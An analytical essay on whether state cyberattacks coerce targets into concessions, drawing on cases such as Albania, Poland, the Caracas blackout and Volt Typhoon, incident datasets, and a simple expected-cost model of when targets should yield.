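Hardening probably sets the attackers back more, because it can make months of their work useless. In August CERT Polska explained how the hackers had reached the smaller plant and told other companies how to protect themselves. It had found the same weakness in many Polish networks and believed the weakness was common abroad. In July Britain and its partners also published advice explaining how Centre 16 breaks into routers. How much the attackers lose depends on how many companies act on this advice.

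Albania also says its defences have improved, which Rama credited to cooperation with Israel, according to 24 Orë's *Nga sulmet e Iranit, të parët në botë për sigurinë kibernetike*. The evidence is mixed. Antoniuk's *Iran-linked hackers claim cyberattack on Albania’s parliament email systems* reports that the 2026 attack on parliament left the main systems and website online, but staff and lawmakers could not use their computers and email for several hours. That was much milder than the disruption of 2022, but one institution's email is also a smaller target than a country's online services.

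When a government stays silent about an attack, the attacker loses little, except perhaps some publicity. Silence does not work well against Homeland Justice, which announces its own attacks on Telegram. It might have worked better for Poland, where few people would have noticed the failed attack if the government had said nothing. Poland did keep the turbine shutdown quiet for more than seven months, while investigators were still working out how it had happened. During that time, other companies with the same weakness may have had no warning, unless CERT Polska contacted them privately.

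Neither sanctions nor public blame stopped later attacks. Homeland Justice attacked Albania repeatedly after the United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry, and the attack on Poland came five years after the EU sanctioned Russian hackers over NotPetya. The hackers might have attacked more often without these penalties, but there is no good way to find out.

Naming an attacker can also affect whether a government gives in. Once Rama had blamed Iran on television, expelling the 3,000 MEK exiles from Albania would have looked like surrender. The government could still have made concessions that few people would know about, such as privately asking the group's leaders to cancel a rally.

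## Caracas and Volt Typhoon: power cuts in support of force, and access held in reserve

The hackers who attacked Albania and Poland tried to do damage that their victims would feel. Hackers can also help soldiers who are about to use force, as US government hackers probably did in Venezuela in January 2026. Or they can keep hidden access to another country's infrastructure in case their government needs it later. American officials say China has been doing this in the United States since 2021, through a group of hackers known as Volt Typhoon.

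### The Caracas blackout

Early on 3 January 2026, American forces with about 150 aircraft raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Parts of the city lost power during the raid. President Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had begun "layering different effects" to clear a path for the troops.

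Neither man mentioned a cyberattack on the grid. Unnamed officials later told The New York Times that American hackers had cut the power and could restore it within minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. In a 2026 statement, U.S. Cyber Command said only that its staff had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission. An officer on the Joint Staff told senators that the groundwork for this had started long before the raid, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’*. These official statements would also fit an attack on radars or telephones.

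Accounts conflict on how long the blackout lasted. The officials who spoke to the Times said most residents lost power only briefly, but that some neighbourhoods near the base where soldiers captured Maduro were without power for up to 36 hours. SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated* gives three days. That is probably a mistake, because the article cites SecurityWeek's summary of the same Times report, and that summary says 36 hours.

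In CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan digital rights advocate with colleagues in the country, described a much shorter outage, with power returning within minutes in a few areas and within a couple of hours elsewhere. But a 4 January statement from the state power company, Corpoelec, translated by Airwars (2026), lists more than 40 neighbourhoods that still had no electricity the day after the raid. Corpoelec had a motive to make the attack sound severe, but its list is consistent with the 36-hour figure.

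### Hackers or gunfire

Videos and photographs from two Caracas substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar, show bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil. Others show damage at a third substation inside Fuerte Tiuna, a large military base. Grid specialists who watched the footage told CyberScoop that this damage alone could have caused the outages. One of them, Patrick Miller, wondered why anyone who planned to shoot at the substations would also need hackers. The physical evidence makes it hard to believe the account in Fortune (2026), which attributed the blackout to "a precise and invisible manipulation of the industrial control systems" rather than to bombs or cut power lines.

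There is some evidence for hacking too. Gary Barlet, a former US Air Force cyber officer, noted in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* that the lights went out at once, without the flickering of an ordinary failure. He also noted that several substations had power again within two hours, and said that "if they bombed it, it wouldn't come back on right away."

The sudden darkness is weak evidence of a cyberattack, because gunfire can also cut power instantly. The quick recovery is better evidence, although engineers can sometimes route electricity around a damaged substation. By 4 January Corpoelec had restored power to Caricuao, even though the Panamericana substation that normally supplies it was badly damaged. J. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, pointed out to Axios that spies or Venezuelan accomplices could have flipped switches by hand.

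The most likely explanation is that the Americans used several methods. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a combination of jamming, possibly hacking, and graphite bombs, which short-circuit electrical equipment. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, suggested to CyberScoop that hackers might have switched off some equipment first so that more missiles got through to destroy it. A combination of methods would explain why some areas lost power for minutes and others for more than a day. Prado de María, for example, which gets its electricity from Panamericana, still had no power on 4 January.

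Venezuela's grid had been failing for years, so even if hackers did black out part of Caracas, they might not be able to do the same to a well-run grid. Maduro blamed American hackers for a nationwide blackout in 2019, but most experts attributed it to decay and a fire that destroyed transmission lines.

### Why the blackout was brute force

Nobody asked Venezuelans to do anything in exchange for electricity. The planners needed surprise, so they could hardly have announced a demand beforehand, and once the soldiers reached Maduro, concessions from him no longer mattered. The blackout was useful only if it confused his defenders while the helicopters came in, and an outage of an hour or two could be long enough for that.

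The hackers' contribution may not have been essential. RUSI argues that the raid depended on disabling air defences, which jamming or missiles could have done with or without a blackout. The officials who spoke to the Times said hackers had also interfered with air defence radars, which may have helped the troops more than the blackout did.

RUSI nevertheless sees the hacking as part of a wider coercive campaign to gain access to Venezuelan oil. In December 2025, a week after American forces seized a tanker carrying Venezuelan crude, a cyberattack took down the website of the state oil company, PDVSA, and reportedly halted deliveries. PDVSA blamed Washington, but nobody has independently confirmed this. If the United States was responsible, this attack is more likely than the blackout to have been coercion, because Maduro was still in office and could have given in.

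On 6 January Trump announced that Venezuela would turn over up to 50 million barrels of oil, to be sold at market prices, while PDVSA said it was still negotiating. If Maduro's successors made any concession, the obvious explanation would be that American soldiers had just seized their president and might come back.

### Volt Typhoon

Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to infrastructure in peacetime for possible later disruption. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon began entering networks on Guam and the American mainland in mid-2021. Guam is a US island in the western Pacific whose air and naval bases would be important in a war over Taiwan.

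Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of the United States and four allies exposed the campaign on 24 May 2023. Microsoft judged, with medium confidence, that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. They had also entered utilities, transport companies and government bodies. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reports that they spent 300 days in "the US electric grid" in 2023, but the victim was a small public utility in Massachusetts. Volt Typhoon is not known to have cut off anyone's power or water.

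American authorities tried to push Volt Typhoon out by removing malicious software from hundreds of hijacked routers the group used to hide its traffic, an operation they announced in January 2024, according to AllSides' *US disrupts Chinese hacking campaign targeting critical infrastructure, officials say* (2024).

The group adapted by routing its traffic through short-lived chains of hijacked devices, and it can build a new chain in less than two minutes, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). Black Lotus Labs, the research team that found the chains, has notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy and rail organisations. Unnamed sources in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said Energy Department facilities were also affected. The researchers' lead investigator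 said the operation was hard to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down". The chains are only the route to the victims, so we cannot infer from them how many power companies the hackers could shut down.

In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the internet domains of two other Chinese hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter (Justice Department, 2026). Court documents attribute them to a state-sponsored group called QTFY, whose members work for a company in Nanjing. The victims include NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court documents also mention power companies.

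Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, calls QTFY's network a tool for espionage and treats it as separate from the one Volt Typhoon used. He expects China to keep rebuilding whatever the United States takes down. Since the American operation against Volt Typhoon's router network, a sister network has more than doubled in size.

### The Geneva meeting

China seems to have used Volt Typhoon as a threat at a half-day meeting with American officials in Geneva in December 2024. The main account, The Wall Street Journal's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025), relies on unnamed current and former American officials. The Americans stressed the danger of pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure and said they could view it as an act of war. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's Foreign Ministry, then indicated that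 the intrusions resulted from American military backing for Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own.

According to the Journal, the remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", and no Chinese official directly claimed the hacking, but most of the American delegation heard a tacit admission and a warning. China's embassy in Washington did not answer the newspaper's questions about the meeting and accused the United States of slander. Some headlines said that China had "admitted" the attacks, while Schneier (2025) chose a more careful title, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*.

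Even if the Americans understood Wang correctly, they could not be sure what he wanted. He linked the intrusions to support that Washington was already giving Taiwan, which suggests compellence, since the United States might end the intrusions by reducing that support. Officials at the meeting, and others briefed on it, thought China wanted to scare the United States out of joining a future war, which would be deterrence. Nobody reported a Chinese offer to withdraw the hackers if the United States reduced its support or agreed to stay out of a war.

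US officials may have learned something from the hint about who was behind the threat. The Biden administration had wanted to convey its doubts that President Xi Jinping fully knew what the hackers were doing. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, thought an official would acknowledge the intrusions only on orders from the top of Xi's government.

### American code in Russia's grid

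The United States has reportedly made a similar threat. In June 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had planted computer code in Russia's power grid in 2018. *What a U.S. Operation in Russia Shows About the Limits of Coercion* (Jensen, 2019) treats the operation as a signal to Moscow about the risks of interfering in the 2018 congressional elections, as Russia had in the 2016 presidential election.

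The condition was fairly clear, but Jensen doubted the threat was believable. He asked what Russian action would lead Washington to black out cities in a nuclear-armed country, whose leaders might take the power cut for the start of a larger attack. He also thought the operation gave Russia and China a chance to study American methods and strengthen their own networks, so the United States might lose access it would need in a war.

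American intelligence agencies later concluded that Russia had also tried to influence the 2020 election, but they did not see the persistent attempts to break into election systems that they had seen in 2016. The code in the grid might have contributed to this restraint, but so might better defences or a change of tactics in Moscow. Jensen had warned that it would be difficult to prove that "a few lines of computer code" had changed the strategy of Putin's inner circle.

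### Whether hidden access can deter

China can at least offer to withhold harm, because Volt Typhoon has not yet done any that is publicly known. Revealing a capability usually leads the target to remove it, but Microsoft and the American government had exposed the campaign 19 months before the Geneva meeting, so Wang revealed little. The hackers' ability to rebuild their routes also helps China, because the United States can never be sure it has found every intrusion.

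The threat is also weaker because Washington does not know how much damage China could do. A president deciding whether to defend Taiwan would already be thinking about thousands of military deaths and the risk of nuclear war. Power cuts at home would add to the pressure but seem unlikely to decide the question, and they might anger Americans who had wanted to stay out of the conflict. The threat might have more influence in a smaller crisis, such as a partial blockade of Taiwan, where the United States had less at stake.

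The hackers' behaviour suggests that deterrence is not their main purpose. Black Lotus Labs found that they work hard to stay hidden, which would make little sense if China mostly wanted to frighten Washington. The intrusions on Guam and in communications networks fit a plan to slow American forces at the start of a war, which would be brute force, like the blackout in Caracas. A threat to small water utilities on the mainland looks more like punishment. China can wait until a crisis to choose between these uses.

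There is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon has changed American policy toward Taiwan. In December 2025, a year after the Geneva meeting, the Trump administration announced arms sales to the island worth more than $10 billion. If American support weakens, the trade war between the United States and China will be a more obvious explanation than the hackers. Segal and Ferren (2026), in *Changing China's Cyber Calculus*, argue that the United States needs a strategy to counter China's "leverage" in cyberspace. China may well have such leverage, but it has not yet visibly won any concessions with it.

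The American warning in Geneva did not work either. Washington told China how seriously it took these intrusions, but 22 months later Volt Typhoon was still building new chains of hijacked devices every day.

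## What the cases share, and what counts of hundreds of incidents show

Few of the attacks described so far won anything from their targets. The table covers the main ones that could have been attempts at coercion. It leaves out the Caracas blackout, which was brute force rather than coercion, but includes Stuxnet because some scholars think it influenced Iran's decision to negotiate.

| Case | Demand | Harm and how long it lasted | Concession | Response |
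|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007 | Russian politicians wanted a statue put back | Websites attacked for three weeks; two banks offline for 45 to 90 minutes | None | National cyber strategy; NATO cyber defence policy |
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | End enrichment, but Iran did not know of the attack | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges; up to 18 months' delay | None clearly due to it | Iran installed more centrifuges |
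| Sony, 2014 | Drop a film | About 3,000 computers wiped; weeks of leaks | Release cancelled for six days, then reduced | U.S. sanctions |
| South Korean reactors, 2014 | Shut three reactors | Stolen documents published | None | Reactors kept running |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 and 2016 | None stated | About 225,000 customers for up to six hours; a fifth of Kyiv for 75 minutes | None | Better defences; U.S. charges |
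| NotPetya, 2017 | None, apart from a fake ransom note | Perhaps $10 billion worldwide; days or weeks of repairs | None | Sanctions and charges |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | 75 bitcoin | Pipeline shut for five days | Paid in full | Most of the bitcoin seized; new security rules |
| Iranian petrol stations, 2021 and 2023 | Vague: end "aggression" | Fuel sales disrupted across the country | None known | Leaks of Israelis' data after the first attack |
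| Costa Rica, 2022 | $10 million, then $20 million | Customs system down for about two months | None | State of emergency; foreign aid |
| Albania, from 2022 | Expel an Iranian exile group | Online public services disrupted | At most a police raid on the exiles | Broke off relations with Iran |
| Kyivstar, 2023 | None stated | 24 million phone users; up to eight days | None | Repairs and an investigation |
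| Poland, 2025 | None | One turbine stopped; nobody lost heat | None | Public blame; stricter rules promised |
| Volt Typhoon, since 2021 | Unclear, but linked to Taiwan | None known | None known | Exposure; routers cleaned |

Only Sony and Colonial Pipeline clearly gave the attackers something they had asked for. Both companies knew what the attackers wanted and stood to lose much less by complying than they feared losing if they refused. A clear demand was not enough, since Costa Rica and the operator of the South Korean reactors also received one and refused. Longer disruption did not reliably make victims comply either, since Costa Rica held out far longer than Colonial.

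These cases are famous partly because something unusual happened in them, so we can't use them to estimate how often cyberattacks win concessions. Researchers have therefore tried to count every known operation, including the unremarkable ones.

### How often states won concessions

The best-known count is in the 2018 book *Cyber Strategy*, by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness. They examined 192 cyber exchanges between rival states and found that 11 of them, or 5.7 percent, had produced an observable concession. They used their own Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset (DCID), in which each entry is a whole operation involving a pair of rival states and may include thousands of separate intrusions.

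Valeriano (2018), in a talk also called *Cyber Strategy*, explained that the team counted a success when the target's behaviour changed in a way that gave the attacker a strategic advantage. This is looser than requiring the target to move toward a demand, because a government can help its attacker by blundering. But the team was strict about Sony, which it coded as a failure because the outcome "was not what North Korea intended". Newsome (2018), reviewing the book in *Cyber Strategy*, disagrees, pointing out that cinemas and then Sony gave way and that other producers became warier of offending governments. Counting Sony as a success would raise the success rate only to about 6.3 percent, so the disagreement matters more for the definition of success than for the rate.

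Most of the successes were unlike the cases described so far. In a 2019 Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen used a larger version of the dataset, with 272 operations up to 2016, and again found only 11 that had won even a temporary concession. Most of these were part of long American campaigns against foreign hackers, usually Chinese or Russian. The Americans monitored the hackers' networks and then struck back at particular threats. They typically aimed to make another state's spies back off, not to change a government's foreign policy by cutting off a city's electricity.

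All 11 operations came with other pressure, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats. For example, the United States retaliated covertly against Chinese hackers while seeking the 2015 agreement that limited commercial cyber espionage. China may have signed because of the retaliation, but the threat of sanctions is at least as good an explanation. The 5.7 percent is therefore the share of operations that a concession accompanied or followed, whether or not the hacking caused it.

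Newsome mainly objects that the percentage is misleading, because most of the 192 operations were never meant to compel anyone. The book itself argues that states usually hack to steal secrets or shape later dealings with a rival. Newsome compares the percentage with a well-known finding that terrorists achieve their political objectives only 7 percent of the time, which he thinks is just as easy to misread.

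He is right about the denominator. The team's later version of the dataset, covering 2000 to 2020, contains 433 incidents, according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. (The journal article that followed, Maness, Valeriano and colleagues' *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (2023), gives 429.) Of the incidents, 61 percent were espionage, 28 percent were simple disruption, and only 10.7 percent were what the team calls degradation, meaning attacks that damage or destroy part of the target's networks. Targets made concessions in 2.8 percent of all incidents, or about 12.

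If none of those 12 concessions came from espionage, the rate for all other incidents was about 7 percent. If all of them came from degradation, about a quarter of degradation attacks succeeded, which is an upper limit but not an absurd one. In a 2017 working paper, summarised in The IT Law Wiki's *Cyber Compellence*, Jensen, Valeriano and Maness found that the rare concessions usually followed American operations and often involved degradation. So a powerful state that damages its rival's networks while also applying other pressure may win concessions much more often than 2.8 percent of the time.

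How researchers define success matters even more. In *Victory in Cyberspace*, Gomez (2017) reviewed a decade of incidents associated with states and concluded that about half had met their aims. His sample ranged from espionage to coercion, and espionage succeeds if it obtains the information sought, even if the victim's behavior doesn't change.

The share of incidents that produced a concession fell from 4.5 percent in the previous version of the dataset to 2.8 percent in the newer one, according to the Modern War Institute article, but this is weak evidence that cyber coercion is getting less effective. Each version contains about a dozen concessions, while the number of incidents has more than doubled since the book. States may have won no new concessions between 2017 and 2020, or the researchers may have found more minor incidents from earlier years.

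### Russia's record

CSIS used the same dataset to look at Russia alone. None of Russia's 28 recorded operations against Ukraine between 2000 and 2020 won a concession. Only one of its 113 operations against all rivals did, a rate of 0.88 percent, which CSIS misprints as 0.088.

Russia's 28 failures in 28 operations against Ukraine would not be surprising even if Russia were as successful as the average attacker. If each operation independently had a 2.8 percent chance of winning something, all 28 would fail about 45 percent of the time. At that rate, we would expect about three successes across all 113 operations rather than one, which is a small difference. The operations against Ukraine also belonged to one long dispute, so it may be more accurate to treat them as a single Ukrainian refusal, repeated many times, than as 28 separate tests.

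The same data give some idea of how targets respond. Valeriano and Jensen found that 89 of the 272 operations up to 2016 drew a cyberattack in return within a year, and 54 of those replies were minor, such as defaced websites. Most governments in the case table also avoided openly retaliating with cyberattacks, though they often imposed sanctions or improved their defences, which this count leaves out. The DCID team's own example of a cyberattack that affected foreign policy is Albania's expulsion of Iranian diplomats, which was the opposite of what Iran wanted.

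### Cyberattacks and the timing of fighting

A count of concessions would miss smaller effects, such as a commander holding fire for a few days. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) looked for such effects in eastern Ukraine. They collected 1,841 cyberattacks from August 2013 to February 2016 and 26,289 violent events from the last two years of that period, keeping only those that more than one source had reported. They then counted each side's physical attacks and cyberattacks for each day.

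They then estimated how well the recent past of all four series predicted each one:

Yₜ = B₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + BₚYₜ₋ₚ + GXₜ + μ₀ + μ₁t + eₜ

Here Yₜ is the set of four counts on day t, and the B terms measure how strongly the counts on each of the previous p days predict Yₜ. Xₜ stands for elections, ceasefires and holidays, which might affect both hacking and fighting, and G measures their influence. The remaining terms are a constant, a steady trend over time and an error. If hackers were compelling the enemy to fight less, a burst of cyberattacks by one side should have preceded a drop in the other side's violence.

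Cyberattacks explained little of the violence between the Ukrainian government and the rebels, while fighting on the ground predicted more fighting. When the rebels attacked more, government attacks rose and peaked about two days later. Over 30 days, unexpected changes in government violence explained about 12 percent of the variation in rebel violence, while pro-Ukrainian cyberattacks explained practically none of it. Pro-rebel cyberattacks explained about 2 percent of the variation in government violence. The two sides' hackers also did not seem to react to each other.

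The result held when Kostyuk and Zhukov used only Russian or only Ukrainian news sources. When they extended the analysis to February 2016, cyberattacks did help predict violence in some tests, but still explained very little of its daily variation. They repeated the analysis for Syria, with 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 violent events between 2011 and 2016, and found much the same pattern. They are more cautious about Syria because many other armed groups and foreign powers were fighting there.

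This is good evidence that minor hacking did not affect the fighting from day to day, but much weaker evidence about attacks on infrastructure. The most common cyberattacks in the Ukrainian data were floods of junk traffic and hacks of surveillance cameras, and one volunteer group, the Ukrainian Cyber Forces, carried out 76 percent of the total. Its leader, Eugene Dokukin, vowed to continue until the rebels laid down their arms. That was an unusually clear demand, but blocking websites gives armed rebels little reason to surrender. Kostyuk and Zhukov's main analysis also ends in February 2015, ten months before hackers first cut off electricity in Ukraine.

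Kostyuk and Gartzke (2022), in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, summarise their statistical study of whether rival states hacked instead of fighting or to support fighting between 2000 and 2010. Usually they did neither, and cyber and military campaigns went on independently. Kostyuk and Gartzke attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating the two and to their different purposes, since hackers are good at getting information and armies at taking territory.

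Kostyuk and Gartzke did find an indirect connection. Countries with more internet access tended to have more cyber conflict and less conventional conflict. Kostyuk and Gartzke suggest that this is because states increasingly compete over information, which has become more valuable relative to land. This does not mean that a particular cyberattack prevents a particular war. They treat their result as a general pattern with exceptions such as Stuxnet.

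Russia had a chance to use hacking instead of force in the weeks before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In January, while Russia was negotiating with NATO and Ukraine, hackers defaced 70 Ukrainian websites and planted data-erasing malware in government computers. Microsoft found the malware before it did serious harm. In February, hackers disrupted PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest commercial bank, for a few hours. Some observers thought Moscow was using the attacks to press Kyiv and NATO to accept its demands. Kostyuk and Gartzke consider the purpose unclear. If the attacks were meant as pressure, Russia gave them little time to work before invading.

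Their statistical data end in 2010, before most of the cases in the table, so states may have become better at coordination since then. The result fits awkwardly with the 11 successes in Valeriano and Jensen's paper, all of which involved other kinds of pressure. If hacking wins concessions mainly as part of a larger effort, and states seldom combine it with military campaigns, researchers have had few chances to study the strongest combination.

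### Newer and larger datasets

Researchers have since built much larger datasets. *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*, by Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn, describes a collection that had reached 16,382 events by early 2026, going back to 2014 and covering 175 countries. Criminals were responsible for 74.5 percent of the events up to the end of 2025 and politically motivated activists for 13.2 percent. DCID leaves out attacks by criminals, the only attackers who are regularly paid, and by other non-state groups, so its count of concessions does not cover Colonial Pipeline or Costa Rica.

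Since 2025 the Maryland team has also recorded the extent and duration of each disruption. Researchers could use this to test whether longer outages win more concessions. The fields that Harry and colleagues list cover the attacker's motive and the damage but not how the victim responded, so researchers would first have to add that.

In 2025 the Maryland team began searching news in more than 65 languages, and the American share of events in its data fell from 48.8 percent to 36.9 percent. Harry and colleagues think this reflects better coverage of other countries rather than a change in hackers' behaviour. Older datasets may therefore have missed many attacks on countries whose news seldom appears in English.

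EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contained more than 3,400 politically or security-relevant operations from 2000 to 2024, nearly eight times as many as DCID. EuRepoC updates the dataset as new evidence about old incidents appears, but keeps fixed copies so that others can check published results.

The totals are hard to compare because researchers divide up attacks differently. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) allows one event to be the culmination of many technical actions. A separate dataset of attacks on critical infrastructure since 1992, described in the university's *SMICI Codebook* (2023), lists every target separately. Conti's attack on Costa Rica, which affected 27 institutions by the president's count, could be counted as one failure or 27.

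Nobody seems to have published a worldwide count of concessions for the years after 2020. The CSIS count from the start of the 2022 invasion covers only one attacker and less than six months.

### What the counts miss

All these datasets depend mainly on public information, so an attack that won a secret concession would look like a failure. Small concessions are the easiest to hide, and the Sony and Colonial cases suggest they are also the easiest to win.

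About 31 of the 421 incidents without a known concession would have to be secret successes to raise DCID's rate from 2.8 percent to 10 percent. That many is possible, but most of those incidents were espionage, in which the attacker usually hoped to go unnoticed.

A threat can also work without an attack. Counts of incidents leave out the companies that were afraid to show *The Interview* online, and would leave out any government that Volt Typhoon deterred.

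Other omissions make cyber coercion look more successful than it is. Valeriano and Maness (2018), in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, acknowledge that researchers can rarely observe failed attempts to break in, and that incident data record what happened, not what the attacker intended. A state may try to shut down a power station, get no further than the office email and leave no public trace, so its failure is not counted.

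Lonergan and Poznansky argue that leaders often turn to hacking when they want to do something but are unwilling to take stronger measures. The target may notice this reluctance and decide to hold out. Some of the recorded failures may therefore come from disputes in which the attacker was not very determined, and where sanctions or a limited air strike might have failed too.

No cyberattack has caused a long national blackout, and this is the most serious gap in the evidence. DCID rates severity from 0 to 10, where 10 means massive loss of life. None of Russia's operations against Ukraine up to 2020 rated above 5, and no incident in the dataset rated above 6. Researchers can say a good deal about stolen files and outages of a few hours, but they have no cases from which to estimate what a government would do after a month without electricity.

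Russia's missile strikes on Ukraine are the nearest substitute, but they came with very large demands. A government that faced the same damage and a much smaller demand might give in, but neither the cases nor the datasets include an example.

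## Why cyberattacks are weak instruments of coercion

A government that receives a demand backed by hackers can weigh the risk of another attack against the loss of whatever it would concede. Conceding may not prevent another attack. This trade-off explains why even damaging attacks have won so little, and also why a few have succeeded.

### When a target should yield

Let D be the damage a further attack would do, r the probability of that attack if the target refuses, c the probability if it complies, and C the cost of conceding. Refusing costs the target rD on average, and complying costs C + cD. The target therefore gains by yielding only if

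C < (r − c) × D

Suppose another attack would cost a country 0.5 percent of its annual GDP, the top of the early estimates for NotPetya's effect on Ukraine, and that the chance of attack is 50 percent if the country refuses a demand and 30 percent if it concedes. Conceding then reduces the expected loss by 0.2 × 0.5 percent, or 0.1 percent of GDP, so the country should give up no more than that. In an economy of $100 billion, roughly the size of Ukraine's in 2017, that is $100 million. The probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them in a real case. But on these numbers, even an attack as bad as NotPetya would justify only a small concession, and Kyiv surely valued its ties with Europe at more than $100 million.

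In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Gartzke calls the damage from earlier attacks "sunk", because the target can't recover it whatever it does next. A blackout that has already ended should therefore influence a government only through what it reveals about future blackouts.

Governments can also spend on defence instead of conceding. In the example, the country should pay at most $100 million to reduce the risk of attack from 50 to 30 percent. If $50 million of security work would reduce the risk as much, the government should do the work and refuse the demand. That may be why targets so often respond to attacks by hardening their networks.

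The formula assumes leaders care only about average losses. A frightened government might concede more than the average loss would justify to avoid the worst case. Gomez's paper for the Elcano Royal Institute mentions an opposite tendency: people dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so leaders may cling to what they have even when resisting does more harm than conceding.

*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) applied coercion theory to cyberattacks. Erica Lonergan (formerly Borghard) and Poznansky later wrote that coercion requires a clear demand, a credible threat, harm that outweighs the benefits of defiance, and reassurance that compliance will bring relief. All of these are hard to achieve with cyberattacks.

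### Damage that engineers can repair

Cyberattacks usually do little lasting damage because engineers can undo most of it. Gartzke accepts that shutting down power grids or airports could be tremendously costly, but he expects engineers to repair most such damage quickly and fairly cheaply.

Gartzke uses Pearl Harbor to illustrate the limits of temporary damage. In 1941 Japan hoped to cripple the American fleet for long enough to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia and fortify its gains. Gartzke asks what would have happened if Japanese bombs could have disabled ships only for hours, days or perhaps weeks. Japan would still have provoked a war with the United States, but would have had much less time to profit from the surprise. He concludes that a cyberattack achieves little unless the attacker follows it with conventional force, and that cyberwar therefore mostly helps states that are already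 strong.

This argument is more convincing about conquest than about coercion. A coercer does not need to weaken its victim permanently, as long as the victim wants the pain to stop. Colonial Pipeline paid its ransom during a shutdown of only five days. Iran won concessions from Washington by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which did much of its harm by delaying oil rather than destroying it. Temporary damage can coerce if the attacker can keep inflicting it, but hackers seldom can, because the people who restore the service also search for the intruders.

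D also depends on what the target's leaders value. Gomez points out that a government concerned mainly with controlling what its citizens read online may not give in to an attack on its banks. An attacker can therefore cause a great deal of disruption without threatening what those leaders care about most.

### Threats that show the defender what to fix

A threat has to be believable, but proving that it is real can make it harder to carry out. Gartzke imagines a foreign power that can switch off American mobile networks. American officials may suspect a bluff if it offers no proof, but proof would show American engineers where to look. He calls such advantages "use and lose" capabilities. By contrast, the United States could let its enemies know about its stealth aircraft because those enemies were slow to find countermeasures.

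Revealing a weakness lets the target repair it, which lowers the chance of a successful attack whether or not the target complies. If repairs halve both r and c in the example, the largest concession worth making also halves, to 0.05 percent of GDP.

An attacker whose malware is discovered can lose its spies as well as its code. Gomez notes that Stuxnet depended on a network of spies to get the malware into a plant that was not connected to the internet. Once Iran found the malware, it had reason to look for the spies.

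An article in War on the Rocks proposes that an attacker get around the problem by deliberately giving away a "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to the program's maker, and perhaps even telling the target where to find it. The target could reasonably conclude that the attacker had kept other flaws at least as damaging. This might work for a state that everyone believes has a large stock of such flaws, but a less experienced attacker might be giving away its only one. In either case, the target would not learn whether the remaining flaws threaten its power grid or only its email.

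Past attacks can also make a threat credible. After 2015, Russia did not need to prove that its hackers could cause a blackout. But that reputation does not show that they have access to a particular grid today. Borghard and Lonergan's *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) argues that a state may not have a suitable cyberattack ready when it wants to retaliate, and that an attack's effects are uncertain. The paper is about escalation, but a government making threats has the same difficulty.

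Revelation is less of a problem for an attacker that can easily get back in, as Volt Typhoon seems able to do.

### Demands without a signature

Anonymity protects hackers from retaliation, but it also prevents the victim from complying. As Gartzke asks, "How does one surrender to no one in particular?" Anonymity also lets an impostor use somebody else's attack to make demands. Gartzke observes that terrorists work hard to publicise their violence, and thinks an attacker who wants concessions has good reason to claim its work too.

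When the target is unsure what the attacker wants, c, the risk of attack after a concession, rises. Suppose the target in the example is only 50 percent sure which concession the attacker wants, and the wrong one would leave the risk of attack at 50 percent. The average risk after conceding is then 40 percent instead of 30, so the most the target should give up falls by half. Knowing who the attacker is removes only some of this uncertainty. Ukraine blamed Russia for the 2015 blackout almost at once but still had to guess what would prevent another.

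Secrecy also has an advantage for the coercer. Schelling thought compellence was difficult partly because compliance is visible and therefore humiliating. In *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas*, Troitskiy (2026) argues that covert, deniable attacks avoid this problem by letting the target change its behaviour discreetly. His examples include Russian cyber operations and the sabotage of undersea cables in the Baltic.

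Tacit coercion therefore makes it easier for the target to concede, but leaves it less sure which concession would help. It should work best in an old dispute, where the target can easily guess what the attacker wants and can grant it without attracting attention. Albania's 2023 raid on the Iranian exiles' camp is the closest known candidate, since Albania could explain it as ordinary law enforcement.

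### Promises to stop

Schelling saw that a coercer has to make a promise as well as a threat. In a passage that Gomez quotes, he imagines someone saying "move back a mile and I won't shoot". The person who obeys also needs to know that the coercer won't then demand a second mile. Schelling thought this was hard to demonstrate in advance, except through a long record of keeping one's word.

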